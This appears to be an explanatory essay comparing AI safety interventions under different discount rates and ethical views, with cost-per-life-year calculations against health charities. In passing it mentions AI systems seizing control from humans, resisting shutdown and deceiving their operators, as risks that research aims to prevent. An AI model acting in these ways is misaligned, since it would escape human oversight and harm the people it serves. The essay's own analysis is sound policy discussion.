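# Which AI alignment and safety interventions stay top priorities across discount rates and ethical views

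## What is being compared, and what would make a priority robust?

People who want to reduce harm from AI can fund or do very different kinds of work. Some try to stop criminals and terrorists from using AI systems as weapons, and some study how to stop the systems themselves from seizing control. Others draft laws or deal with damage that AI already does. Which work should come first depends partly on ethical questions about how much the future matters and whether people who do not exist yet count, and partly on factual questions about how likely a catastrophe is, how soon it might come and whether anyone can prevent it.

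A hypothetical funder has $1 billion and three advisers. Ruth gives the welfare of future people, however distant, the same weight as that of people alive now. Omar cares only about people alive now. Joan thinks helping people whom AI systems are hurting today should come before larger but less certain benefits to others. All three accept the same forecasts. The funder wants to know whether some way of spending the money would satisfy all three, or whether they have to settle their ethical disagreement first.

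This example is close to a real case. In May 2026 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, announced a fund that divides donations among quite different causes. Its model covers time discounting, moral weights, attitudes to risk and disagreement among ethical views. It applies to marginal dollars, meaning the next ones spent rather than the average of those spent so far.

### Four kinds of work

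An intervention is any work that money or labour can go into. *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, defines "alignment" broadly as "ensuring that AI systems act in accordance with human values and interests", although the term often means a narrow technical field. The funder's options are wider than even this broad definition, and fall into four groups.

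- Misuse prevention stops people from using AI to cause serious harm, for example with engineered pathogens or cyberattacks. The funder could pay biologists to test, before a model's release, whether it will help a user make a dangerous virus.
- Takeover-risk research is the alignment, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and evaluation work meant to keep AI systems from seizing control from humans. One project is to design AI agents that do not resist being shut down.
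- Governance covers laws, standards, company rules and international agreements on how people build and use AI. A campaign for a law that requires safety tests before release would fall here. So would slowing down, the deliberate delay of the most capable AI, though a delay also postpones whatever good the technology would do.
- Near-term harm reduction deals with harms that AI systems cause now, such as discrimination, scams or damage to mental health. The funder could pay for audits of the software that employers use to screen job applicants.

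The groups overlap. For example, testing whether a model deceives its operators is takeover-risk research, and a law requiring that test is governance. But the groups compete for the same billion dollars, and the Global Priorities Institute lists as an open question whether the risk of accidents or misuse is more urgent.

### What the advisers disagree about

A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which later benefits and harms count for less than present ones. US agencies use rates from 2% to 7%, partly because money has other uses in the meantime. Philosophers dispute pure time preference, the part of a discount rate that counts welfare for less only because it comes later. Ruth's rate of pure time preference is zero.

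Whose welfare counts is a separate choice from the discount rate. Ruth holds the total view, on which the best outcome has the most welfare summed over everyone who ever lives, so the loss from human extinction includes every life that would have followed. Omar holds a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. Omar's narrow version counts only people alive now, but Omar need not discount these people's future welfare. A child born last year may be alive in 2100, and Omar can count that child's old age in full.

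Joan's position is about how much weight to give present welfare. She may agree with Ruth that future people count and still think that helping someone who has just lost a job to a faulty algorithm matters more than somewhat reducing the chance of disaster.

### The sum behind a ranking

For all three advisers the worth of an intervention has the same structure:

*value per dollar = (change in the probability of a harm × what is lost if the harm happens × discount factor) ÷ cost*

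The discount factor is 1/(1 + r)^t for a harm t years away at a yearly rate r. If an intervention affects several harms, its terms are added together, with bad side effects counted as negative. For a harm that is already happening, the probability without the intervention is 1, and the change is the share of the harm that the intervention prevents.

The change in probability and the cost are purely factual. The other two terms combine facts with ethical judgments. One depends on how many people would die, which is factual, and on an ethical judgment about which lives to count and how much weight to give them. The other, the discount factor, depends on the date t, which is factual, and on pure time preference, which is an ethical choice.

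In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a package of US government spending against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They assume it lowers the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people within the decade by 0.1 percentage points. With a world population under 9 billion, each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9, so the package saves about 181,500 of 330 million American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, a low official figure for what Americans will pay to avoid small risks of death, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% over ten years, it is $646 billion, which still exceeds the package's $400 billion cost.

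They then change the ethical view to count only people already alive. These people account for about 80% of the American life-years at stake (a life-year is one year of life for one person), so $517 billion remains and the package still passes.

Shulman and Thornley also give a less cautious calculation, in which the benefits are more than twenty times the costs. That ratio is about twelve times the one in their first calculation. Lowering the discount rate from 7% to 3% contributes a factor of 1.5, and valuing a life at $11.8 million contributes a factor of 1.7. The remaining factor of 5 comes from assuming that the package cuts risk by 0.5 percentage points instead of 0.1. The size of this cut is a judgement, and they defend the lower figure by asking the reader to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and to agree that the package would avert a catastrophe in at least one. Because they put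 AI safety and governance at no more than $10 billion of the total cost, the result is little help in deciding which AI project to fund next.

Sometimes an ethical view determines whether a factual dispute matters. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) invert the formula to compute the cost per life-year saved as C/(N × L × R), where C is the cost, N the expected number of events in a century, L the life-years lost in each event and R the share of the risk removed. They use several models of the risk that engineered diseases pose to human survival. One takes its probabilities from an informal survey of conference participants, and another derives them from the accident risks of influenza research. The yardstick for comparison is one common in rich countries' health care, about $100,000 per healthy year of life.

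| | All future generations count | Benefits discounted at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Survey model | $0.125 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Laboratory-accident model | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |

Ruth can fund the work without deciding which model is right, because it passes easily under both. Someone who discounts at 5% has to decide, because the work is a good buy on the survey's numbers and a bad one on the others.

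Many disagreements that sound ethical are about factual assumptions. *Why They Disagree* (2025) traces the reasoning of people with opposing opinions on AI risk. Five speakers held that climate change, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or AI-enabled conflict are more credible threats than an AI takeover, and two held that takeover is too distant to be urgent now. Ruth could accept either claim without changing her ethical views. Rethink Priorities' *Taking Uncertainty Seriously (or, Why Tools Matter)* uses a simulated parliament of ethical views to show that fairly small changes in the factual assumptions, or in how a view is specified, can decide whether that view favours a given project.

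### Three meanings of "robust"

A robust priority may be one that is good on every view, best on every view, or never far from best on any view. Many projects do some good on every view, so the first standard rules out little. A project that is best on every view is clearly the top priority, but such projects are rare. The third standard is the most interesting, and which projects meet it depends on how we measure their distance from the best.

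Decision theorists have studied this for choices under factual uncertainty. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes two standard rules. Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret compares each option with the best one available in each possible state of the world and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. People sometimes confuse the two rules, but they agree only in special cases. *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (2024) compares both with the maximin ratio, which measures each option as a share of the best achievable result and picks the one whose lowest share is highest.

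Ethical views can take the place of states of the world. In an example with made-up numbers, Ruth and Omar hold different ethical views and score three projects, each in their own units of value, with zero for doing nothing.

| | Ruth's score | Omar's score | Worst score | Largest regret | Lowest share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 1,000 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| Project B | 600 | 8 | 8 | 400 | 60% |
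| Project C | 10 | 10 | 10 | 990 | 1% |

All three projects are good on both views, but none is best on both. C ranks first under maximin, A under minimax regret, and B under the ratio, although neither adviser ranks B first.

The first two rules treat Ruth's units and Omar's as the same. This is a problem because multiplying Omar's scores by 1,000 switches the minimax regret choice from A to C without changing what Omar believes. The shares of the best achievable don't change, so they are the safer measure of "never far from best" when views have no common unit. This measure only requires that each adviser can say what doing nothing is worth.

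As with regret, the winner under this measure can depend on what else is on the list. Suppose a funder adds a Project D that scores 5,000 for Ruth and 0.5 for Omar. D's lowest share is only 5%, but it raises the best score for Ruth so much that B's lowest share drops to 12% and A wins with 20%. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes this behaviour for regret and warns that organisations competing for funds could exploit it through the projects they propose. A few extreme scenarios also tend to determine the result. A funder can guard against some of this by fixing the list first and then checking whether the same project still wins without the strangest entries.

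The choice of rule matters more in some cases than in others. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), a study of climate policy, ranked policies by their largest regret and by their average regret. The two rules gave similar results up to 2050, but after that they differed on when the world should start removing more carbon dioxide than it emits.

An intervention is a robust priority if it stays at or near the top when the ethical assumptions change. The most robust intervention would rank first on every view.

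### Why easy agreement deserves suspicion

Almost every ethical view counts an existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential, as terrible, but this alone does not make preventing one the top priority. The catastrophe must also be likely enough and soon enough, and the next dollar must reduce the risk enough, compared with what the same dollar does elsewhere. Suppose an adviser values only the music that people make in the next ten years. Extinction would be a total loss by that standard. But if $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, the expected gain is ten years times 0.0001, or about nine hours of the world's music-making, and $1 billion in grants to musicians very likely buys more than that.

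There is also a statistical reason for doubt. If two advisers' rankings of a hundred projects were unrelated, the advisers would share a favourite one time in a hundred. Real rankings overlap more than that, since what is good for people now is often good for their descendants, but the best project by one standard usually involves some sacrifice on the others. Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that a focus on human survival would favour broad-spectrum diagnostics and countermeasures over ones tailored to a single pathogen. Joan, with a particular outbreak in mind, might well choose the tailored kind. If the advisers ranked only four broad groups, they would share a favourite by chance one time in four, so a shared favourite among groups is less surprising and less informative than one among projects.

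Someone who has spent ten years on a problem may also have a motive to keep ranking it first after changing their mind about ethics. The ranking may be right, but they should be able to show the calculation redone from their new premises.

People with different ethical views can reasonably agree on a priority when the same fact supports it on each view. If a catastrophe is likely and would kill most people alive, Ruth and Omar can both want to prevent it, for different reasons, but their agreement depends on that fact. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about the leading arguments for AI catastrophe affect the relative priority of immediate and distant harms. If the probability of catastrophe falls far enough, Omar may switch to reducing near-term harms while Ruth does not, even though neither has changed their ethical views.

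### How near advanced AI is thought to be

The date enters the formula more than once, and in late 2026 forecasters disagree widely about it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work exists before 2028. Their most important piece of evidence is an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI does part of the research.

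Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of an automated researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the second step because METR's finding is about automating AI research, and many people who expect later dates think a shortage of data from other fields will delay everything after that.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much later date. The survey, run in April and May, asked about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with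 a 25% chance by 2039. The median year for superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, is 2047.

The panel answered before METR's report came out, and the panel's record on nearer-term questions suggests that 2050 is too late. Asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, all three groups of respondents gave medians of three to four hours, and a model passed three hours before the survey closed. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and experts had predicted slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had predicted slightly faster progress. The early dates deserve more weight than the panel's median implies, though Tadepalli's objection to the earliest ones still stands.

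The difference is large for the funder, because at a 7% discount rate a harm two years away keeps 87% of its weight and one 24 years away keeps 20%. Fewer of the people Omar cares about will also be alive to suffer a later harm. An earlier harm leaves less time for research to produce results, so on anyone's view slow projects can do less to change its probability.

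## How much does the discount rate change the order?

The 7% in that comparison is an official US rate, and the British government uses 3.5%. Such a rate combines several reasons for giving later benefits less weight, and the largest one in the British rate does not apply to lives lost in a catastrophe.

### Where a discount rate comes from

The usual starting point is a rule named after Frank Ramsey, who published a theory of saving in 1928. Suppose a project will give society one extra pound's worth of consumption in t years. Its value today depends on how rich people will be by then, since a pound does less for the rich than for the poor. Economists measure this effect with a number μ. When someone's consumption rises by 1%, the welfare they get from one more pound falls by about μ%. If consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g, it will be e^(gt) times as high after t years, and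 the extra pound will add only e^(−μgt) times as much welfare as it would today.

Pure time preference, written δ, shrinks the value of that welfare by a further factor of e^(−δt). Some disaster may also destroy the benefit before anyone enjoys it. If the chance of this is L each year, the pound's expected value shrinks by e^(−Lt). Multiplying all these factors gives e^(−(δ + μg + L)t), so the discount rate is

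*r = δ + μg + L*

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), a supplement to the British government's manual for judging public projects (the Green Book), puts δ at 0.5%, μ at 1, g at 2% and L at 1%:

*0.5% + 1 × 2% + 1% = 3.5%*

More than half of this rate comes from the expectation that people will be richer. That is a reason to care less about giving them money, but a year of life is not worth less to someone because they are rich. HM Treasury therefore leaves out this part of the formula, μg, when a project affects health or survival, and uses 1.5%. The main loss in an AI catastrophe would probably be lives, so 1.5% is the most suitable British rate. The gap between the two rates would widen if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year, because the same formula would then give 11.5% for money and still 1.5% for life-years.

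### What governments use

The Treasury asked two economists for an independent review of its rates, whose advice it is free to reject. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), published on 30 June 2026, recommends 3% for the first 30 years. Freeman and Groom keep δ at 0.5%, raise μ to 1.25 and lower g to 1.5%. They subtract 0.5% for the possibility of rare economic disasters, because an extra pound is worth more to people who have become poor. This gives 1.875%, which they round up to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and other countries' rates. They add 1% because most public projects pay off best when the economy is doing well, which is when extra money matters least.

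Freeman and Groom make an exception for what they call social insurance, meaning projects that help most when society is in serious trouble, such as pandemic preparedness and counter-terrorism. They would discount these projects at 1.5%. There is a strong case for applying this rate to misuse prevention aimed at engineered pathogens. The case is weaker for takeover-risk research if the feared outcome is extinction, because extinction leaves no impoverished survivors, for whom help would be worth more. For extinction and lock-in (a state of the world that is very hard to reverse), they prefer real options analysis, which puts a value on keeping choices open.

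In the technical annexes to their review, Freeman and Groom list catastrophic AI among the dangers that analysts may be unable to assign meaningful probabilities. Discounting doesn't work without probabilities. Freeman and Groom also warn that people have often claimed that odds were impossible to estimate when they were only hard to estimate.

The United States has changed its official discount rates twice in three years. In 2023 the government cut its main rate to 2%. The Office of Management and Budget's *Circular A-4 Appendix* (2023) derives this from 30 years of government bond yields, which averaged 1.7% after inflation, plus 0.3% for a switch to a different measure of inflation. In January 2025 President Trump's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025) restored the 2003 guidance on regulation and its rates of 3% and 7%. *Rescission and Reinstatement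 of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) then replaced the 2023 guidance on federal programmes with the 1992 version. Agencies must again use both 3% and 7% when they weigh a major regulation. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, in *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192*, uses only 7% to add up the savings from deregulation.

There were also reasonable doubts about the 2% rate. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026) points out that central banks deliberately held interest rates down for part of those 30 years, and suggests 3% as the main rate, with 2% and 4% or 5% as alternatives. One percentage point matters a great deal for harms that develop slowly. Lowering the rate from 3% to 2% can more than double the estimated damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, according to *Circular A-4* (2025), a journal article on the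 2023 revision.

### What the rates do to a ranking

The table shows how much weight a harm keeps at a constant rate, where a harm today has a weight of 1.

| | 1.5% | 3.5% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in year 5 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Harm in year 30 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Harm in year 100 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

If the danger is a few years off, ordinary discount rates barely lower the value of averting it. Doubling the rate from 3.5% to 7% reduces the value of preventing a harm in year 5 by 15%. Even at 7%, preventing that harm beats helping people today if it does more than 1.4 times as much good before discounting. Disagreements about the facts are larger. Shulman and Thornley use two estimates of how much their package would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and one is five times the other.

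For a harm in year 100, the required ratio is 31 at 3.5% and nearly 900 at 7%, so interventions whose benefits come late can easily drop in the ranking. In the following example, which uses made-up numbers, the funder compares three projects of equal cost.

| | Good done, undiscounted | At 3.5% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help for people whom AI harms now (year 1) | 100 | 97 | 93 |
| Averting a catastrophe in year 5 | 150 | 126 | 107 |
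| An institution that pays off in year 30 | 400 | 143 | 53 |

The institution falls from first place to last at 7%, while averting the catastrophe stays ahead of present help at every rate. The White House's *Valuing the Future* (2024) describes a similar case in public health, the vaccine against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer. Children get the vaccine at about age 10, and the median age at diagnosis of the cancer is 50. At 7%, a case averted 40 years later has a weight of 0.07, so a cheap vaccine that cuts cancer incidence by 90% might not appear worth its cost. At 2%, the weight is 0.45. A high rate also counts heavily against basic research and the training of future regulators, because their benefits come late. It doesn't do so for a law that requires safety tests from next year, although that is also governance. For slowing AI development, discounting affects both the benefits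 and the dangers that a delay postpones.

Discounting also hurts interventions whose benefit lies mainly in what would follow a catastrophe. If the world's welfare stays level from year to year, the discounted value of all future years is

*1/1.035 + 1/1.035² + 1/1.035³ + … = 1/0.035 ≈ 29*

At a constant discount rate of 3.5%, the entire future counts for about as much as 29 years of present welfare, and 82% of that weight falls in the first 50 years. The total is 14 years at 7% and 67 years at 1.5%.

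Suppose that humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years, and that a catastrophe in year 5 would end it. Without discounting, the loss is about 10,000 years of the world's welfare. With a 3.5% discount rate, the loss is equivalent to 24 years of welfare today. The five-year wait reduces the loss by only 16%, and the rest of the reduction comes from discounting the years after the catastrophe. Discounting at this rate therefore removes most of what future generations add to the case for preventing extinction. Someone who holds the total view but discounts at 3.5% will rank projects more like Omar than like Ruth. The effect is clearest for a refuge that would keep a few thousand people alive through a disaster, because nearly all of its value lies in the descendants they might have centuries later.

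Beard and Kaczmarek argue in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* that a pure time preference only slightly weakens the case for preventing extinction. That is hard to accept if the alternative is a project that helps people now, because even a rate of 0.5% a year reduces the value of a 10,000-year future to that of 200 years. They argue more convincingly that a pure time preference raises the priority of preventing extinction relative to projects that would make a distant future slightly better. At 0.5%, an improvement that begins in a thousand years loses over 99% of its value, whereas preventing extinction soon still protects the next two centuries.

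Several governments use rates that decline over time because nobody knows the right rate for the distant future. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5% forever, a benefit in year 100 has a weight of either 0.37 or 0.008. The average weight is 0.19, which is equivalent to a constant rate of 1.7%, even though the two rates average 3%. The low rate accounts for more of the average weight the further ahead we look.

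HM Treasury's standard rate falls from 3.5% to 3% after year 30 and to 2.5% after year 75. Freeman and Groom recommend 2.5% and then 2.25% for ordinary projects, and 1% and then 0.75% for social insurance. A benefit in year 100 has a weight of 0.05 under the present schedule, compared with 0.03 at a constant 3.5%. The recommended schedules would raise the weight to 0.08 for ordinary projects and 0.34 for social insurance. Whether AI safety work counts as social insurance therefore matters more than the decline in the standard rate. If the present schedule's last rate continued forever, the whole future would be worth 31 years of present welfare, compared with 29 at a constant 3.5%. Under the social insurance schedule it would be worth about 100 years, although Freeman and Groom advise against using any fixed schedule beyond 125 years.

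### When nobody knows the date

The same averaging applies to an uncertain arrival date. Suppose a catastrophe is equally likely to come in two years or in 24. At a 7% discount rate, its expected weight is 0.54, compared with 0.41 for a catastrophe certain to come at the midpoint, in 13 years. The early scenario accounts for 82% of the expected weight. Someone who discounts at this rate and gives the two dates equal odds should care mostly about the early one, if their money can do as much good there.

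Forethought's January 2026 research note, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, compares how much a given effort would achieve if AI research were fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is. It values work against AI takeover as the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. An early date probably means a higher risk, with more of it left for a newcomer to reduce. A later date gives money, staff and knowledge time to grow, but governments and other donors will also have had time to take up the problem.

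Two of the researchers estimated how good a future without takeover would be. Their estimates are rough probabilities of avoiding several other bad outcomes, such as a tiny group seizing power.

| Date of automation | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The two estimates differ in level by a factor of three to five, but both rank 2035 above 2027, by 29% and 54%. The main worry is seizures of power in the 2027 scenario and the influence of authoritarian governments in the 2035 scenario. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should aim at 2027 instead only if they could cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

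Forethought's researchers think it plausible that experienced people who can start work immediately meet this condition. They doubt that funders do, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. This may be less of an obstacle for the funder with $1 billion. For work that improves the future in ways other than preventing takeover, the researchers tentatively favour dates around 2045, because a takeover would waste that work and they think takeover is less likely if AI comes late. They put little trust in the figures and say that on another day they might have rated the future highest for 2027.

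These estimates are about the very long run, so they are of little use to someone who discounts at 3.5%. At that rate, a year of welfare saved in 2027 is worth 32% more than one saved in 2035, and at 7% it is worth 72% more. High rates therefore favour preparing for early dates, but they cannot make a project useful if it will not be ready in time. Forethought lists outreach to high-school students among the work that does much less good if AI research is automated by 2027, and this holds at any discount rate.

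### Should welfare count for less because it comes later?

Ramsey put δ in his formula but called discounting future welfare "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on "the weakness of the imagination". The argument is that if two people suffer equally, the date is no reason to care less about one of them. Small rates also have drastic effects over long periods. At 1% a year, one death today counts as much as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now.

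The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984, and later with the economist Tyler Cowen, that the usual defences of discounting rest on considerations other than time. We can give less weight to extra money for later people if they will be richer, and we can multiply a benefit by its probability if it may never arrive. A blanket discount on later welfare also penalises future people who turn out to be poor. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that these people's richer contemporaries should help them. This reply fails if a catastrophe leaves everyone poorer, and Beard and Kaczmarek accept that expecting one may be a reason to care more about later people.

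Another defence of discounting appeals to special relationships. Parents may care more about their own children than about strangers, and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen suggests that the present generation as a whole may likewise favour the next one over its remote descendants. He concedes that this argument depends on distance in the family tree, which only roughly follows distance in time.

Beard and Kaczmarek add an argument about who can help. They imagine miners trapped in two shafts, joined by a tunnel that people can pass through only from the first to the second. Miners in the second shaft can get help from either side, so rescuers in the first should give some priority to those beside them, whom nobody else can reach. Similarly, people alive now can get help only from each other, while later people can get help from us and from one another. This may be a good reason to leave some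 future problems for later people to solve. It does not apply to extinction in the next few decades, because people born later cannot prevent it.

Economists have raised more technical objections to a zero rate. Tjalling Koopmans showed in 1960 that, under certain plausible conditions, a consistent ranking of endless streams of consumption requires a positive pure time preference. Freeman and Groom argue that in an economy without growth or risk, a planner with a zero rate would not care whether a hospital opens today or in 140 years. They admit that a positive rate is an imperfect solution. At 0.5%, one hospital today is worth about the same as two in 140 years, and most people would presumably still choose the one today.

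Kenneth Arrow's objection to zero pure time preference is probably the best known. He considered an investment that only the first generation can make and that pays a small return forever. With no pure time preference, the endless gains outweigh almost any sacrifice, so the first generation should give up nearly everything. Arrow found this an unacceptable strain. One answer is to keep δ at zero when adding up benefits and use a separate rule to limit the burden on the present. The objection also has little force for the hypothetical funder, who has already decided to give away $1 billion, because it concerns how much the present should sacrifice. Ruth can accept a limit on that sacrifice and still give future welfare full weight when deciding where the money goes.

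There is a case for a pure time preference of zero even among people who are unsure about ethics. Freeman and Groom describe a result by the economist Antony Millner about planners who admit they may change their minds about ethics. These planners come to agree on the discount rate for the distant future, and if they still regard zero as a possible view, their pure time preference for that period tends to zero.

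Experts disagree about δ. In a 2018 survey of economists, the most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%. The median among philosophers in a later survey was zero. Freeman and Groom keep 0.5%, which was also the median in their own survey. Preventing a harm in year 5 is worth 2.5% less at a rate of 0.5% than at zero, and about 5% less at 1.1%. If welfare stays level, the whole future is worth a total of 200 years at 0.5% and 91 years at 1.1%, while at zero the total is however long humanity would have lasted.

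## Is preventing AI catastrophe worth the money if only people alive today count?

A future of 10,000 years matters little to Omar at any discount rate, because almost everyone in it has yet to be born. Omar counts only the years of life that about 8.3 billion people alive today would lose in an extinction. That is still an enormous loss, but the money spent on preventing it might save more of those people if spent another way. Charities that prevent malaria aren't among the funder's four options, but they show what $1 billion could do elsewhere.

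### Who counts on a person-affecting view?

The philosopher Jan Narveson gave these views a slogan in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." The views differ on which people count, and therefore on how bad extinction would be.

- Omar counts only people alive now. All of them will have died in 150 years, so an extinction then would cost nothing.
- Others count everyone who will exist whatever we do. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, gives the example of a bomb with a thousand-year timer. Planting it harms its victims, although none of them is alive yet. On this view, an extinction in a hundred years is bad for everyone who dies in it, but the descendants they would have had don't count.
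- Derek Parfit also described "wide" views. According to the reference entry *Person-affecting views*, an outcome can be bad on a wide view if another possible outcome would have benefited the people in it more. If being born into a good life is a benefit, extinction is bad partly because a long future would have benefited so many people. This comes close to Ruth's total view.

Taken strictly, the middle view may count few people whom Omar leaves out. A large programme affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations there may be hardly anyone who would have existed with or without it.

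Omar cares less about catastrophes that happen later, even without discounting. If people have anywhere from 0 to 65 years left, with each number equally common, the average is the 32.5 years that Lewis uses. After t years, a share 1 − t/65 of them are still alive, and their average remaining life has shrunk by the same factor. A catastrophe then would destroy (1 − t/65)² of the life-years that it would destroy today. This is 85% after 5 years, 72% after 10, 40% after 24 and 5% after 50. For the first two decades, Omar's priorities are close to those of someone who discounts at 3.5% a year.

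### What does a year of life cost?

Lewis estimated what it costs to save a year of life by preventing extinction. In 2018 the world had 7.6 billion people, and at 32.5 years each they had 247 billion life-years left. Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, or 0.01% a year, and a project that removes a hundredth of one year's risk for $1 billion. The assumption about the project comes from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's work on engineered diseases. The gain is

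*0.0001 × 0.01 × 247 billion ≈ 247,000 life-years*

at about $4,000 each. Lewis then replaced the single numbers with ranges and got an expected gain of about 330,000 life-years and a mean cost of $9,200 per life-year, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. The mean is higher than $1 billion divided by the expected gain, which is about $3,000, because runs in which the project achieves almost nothing have huge costs per life-year. A funder who wants to save as many years as possible should use the lower figure.

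Both figures are good value compared with health care in rich countries, but poor value compared with the best health charities. *Our Top Charities*, a list by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, gives average costs per life saved of $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash payments that encourage childhood vaccination and $5,500 for mosquito nets. If a child who is saved lives another 60 years, each year of life costs between $58 and $92. Lewis's figure of $9,200 is at least a hundred times as high. Lewis did not expect preventing extinction to be the best buy on a person-affecting view, and thought we should be suspicious if it were.

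The estimate depends heavily on the assumed risk. If the yearly risk is 1% instead of 0.01%, and $1 billion still removes a hundredth of that risk, the cost falls from $9,200 to $92. The table repeats the simple version of Lewis's calculation with 8.3 billion people and more recent estimates of the risk from AI, spread evenly over the years.

| Source of the risk estimate | Yearly risk | Cost per life-year |
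|---|---|---|
| Lewis's assumption in 2018 | 0.01% | $3,700 |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.04% | $900 |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 0.2% | $180 |
| AI safety leaders | 0.4% | $95 |
| A hundred times Lewis's assumption | 1% | $37 |

The experts' figures come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in May and June 2026. It covered a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert puts the chance of this by 2050 at 5% if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid and at 1% if it is slow. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x risk*, 59 people at a February 2026 meeting on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who go to such meetings are probably more worried than other experts, and some respondents thought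 disempowerment much more likely than extinction.

The costs in the table assume that nobody survives, so they are too low if many people would survive. Even with that favorable assumption, only the cost in the 1% row is clearly lower than that of the health charities. The break-even point is a yearly risk of about 0.5%.

Spreading the risk evenly hides the importance of timing. If a 5% risk falls entirely within the next five years, the yearly risk is 1%, and reducing it is a better buy than mosquito nets for as long as the danger lasts. But even with rapid progress, the median expert puts the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 1%, or again about 0.2% a year.

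### A much cheaper estimate from 2022

By 2022, some people deciding where to give had much more favourable numbers. One 2022 calculation, for a world of 8 billion people, gave these costs.

| | Assumption | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $3 billion removes 1% of a 10% risk | $375 |
| Engineered pandemics | $2.4 billion removes 1% of a 3% risk | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $25 billion removes 1% of a 40% risk of 5 billion deaths | $1,250 |
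| Global health | Charity evaluations | $4,500 |

If $3 billion removes 1% of a 10% risk of AI catastrophe, the risk falls by one in a thousand. For 8 billion people, that means 8 million lives saved in expectation, at $375 per life. The figure for pandemics started from a published estimate that $250 billion would remove 1% of the risk, which gave $104,000 per life. This was considered too cautious and was cut about a hundredfold by judgement.

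With today's population, the AI figure falls slightly to $361. But if the risk by 2100 is 2%, the experts' median for slow progress, and the catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, the figure rises to about $18,000. With rapid progress, the experts' median for 2100 is 10%, as in the 2022 calculation, but half of that risk comes after 2050, when most of the life-years Omar cares about will have passed. The cost of saving a life through global health has hardly changed since 2022.

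The most important reply at the time was about diminishing returns. The first billion dollars spent on AI safety may achieve a lot, but if the field goes on to spend tens or hundreds of billions, an extra donation on top of that might do 10 to 100 times less good. Saving a life would then cost between $3,750 and $37,500. AI work would still be slightly cheaper than global health at the lower end of that range, but eight times as expensive at the upper end.

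A simple model of diminishing returns assumes that each doubling of total spending removes the same amount of risk. The value of the next dollar is then inversely proportional to the amount already spent, so it removes a tenth as much risk after $10 billion of spending as after $1 billion. There is some evidence that AI safety is well past its cheapest opportunities. The safety leaders who met in 2026 broadly agreed that the field is short of talent, not money. A funder could pay to train more people, but that takes time.

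Health charities face diminishing returns too. In its *Metrics Report 2025*, GiveWell reports directing $427 million to charities in the year to January 2026 and expecting to save about 86,000 lives, at just under $5,000 each. The true cost is lower, because the count of lives leaves out grants whose main aim is something else. The funder's $1 billion is more than twice that year's total, so some of it might save fewer lives per dollar. But GiveWell expects its grants to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026 and still sees far more need than money, so a steep rise in the cost per life seems unlikely.

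### What would a government pay?

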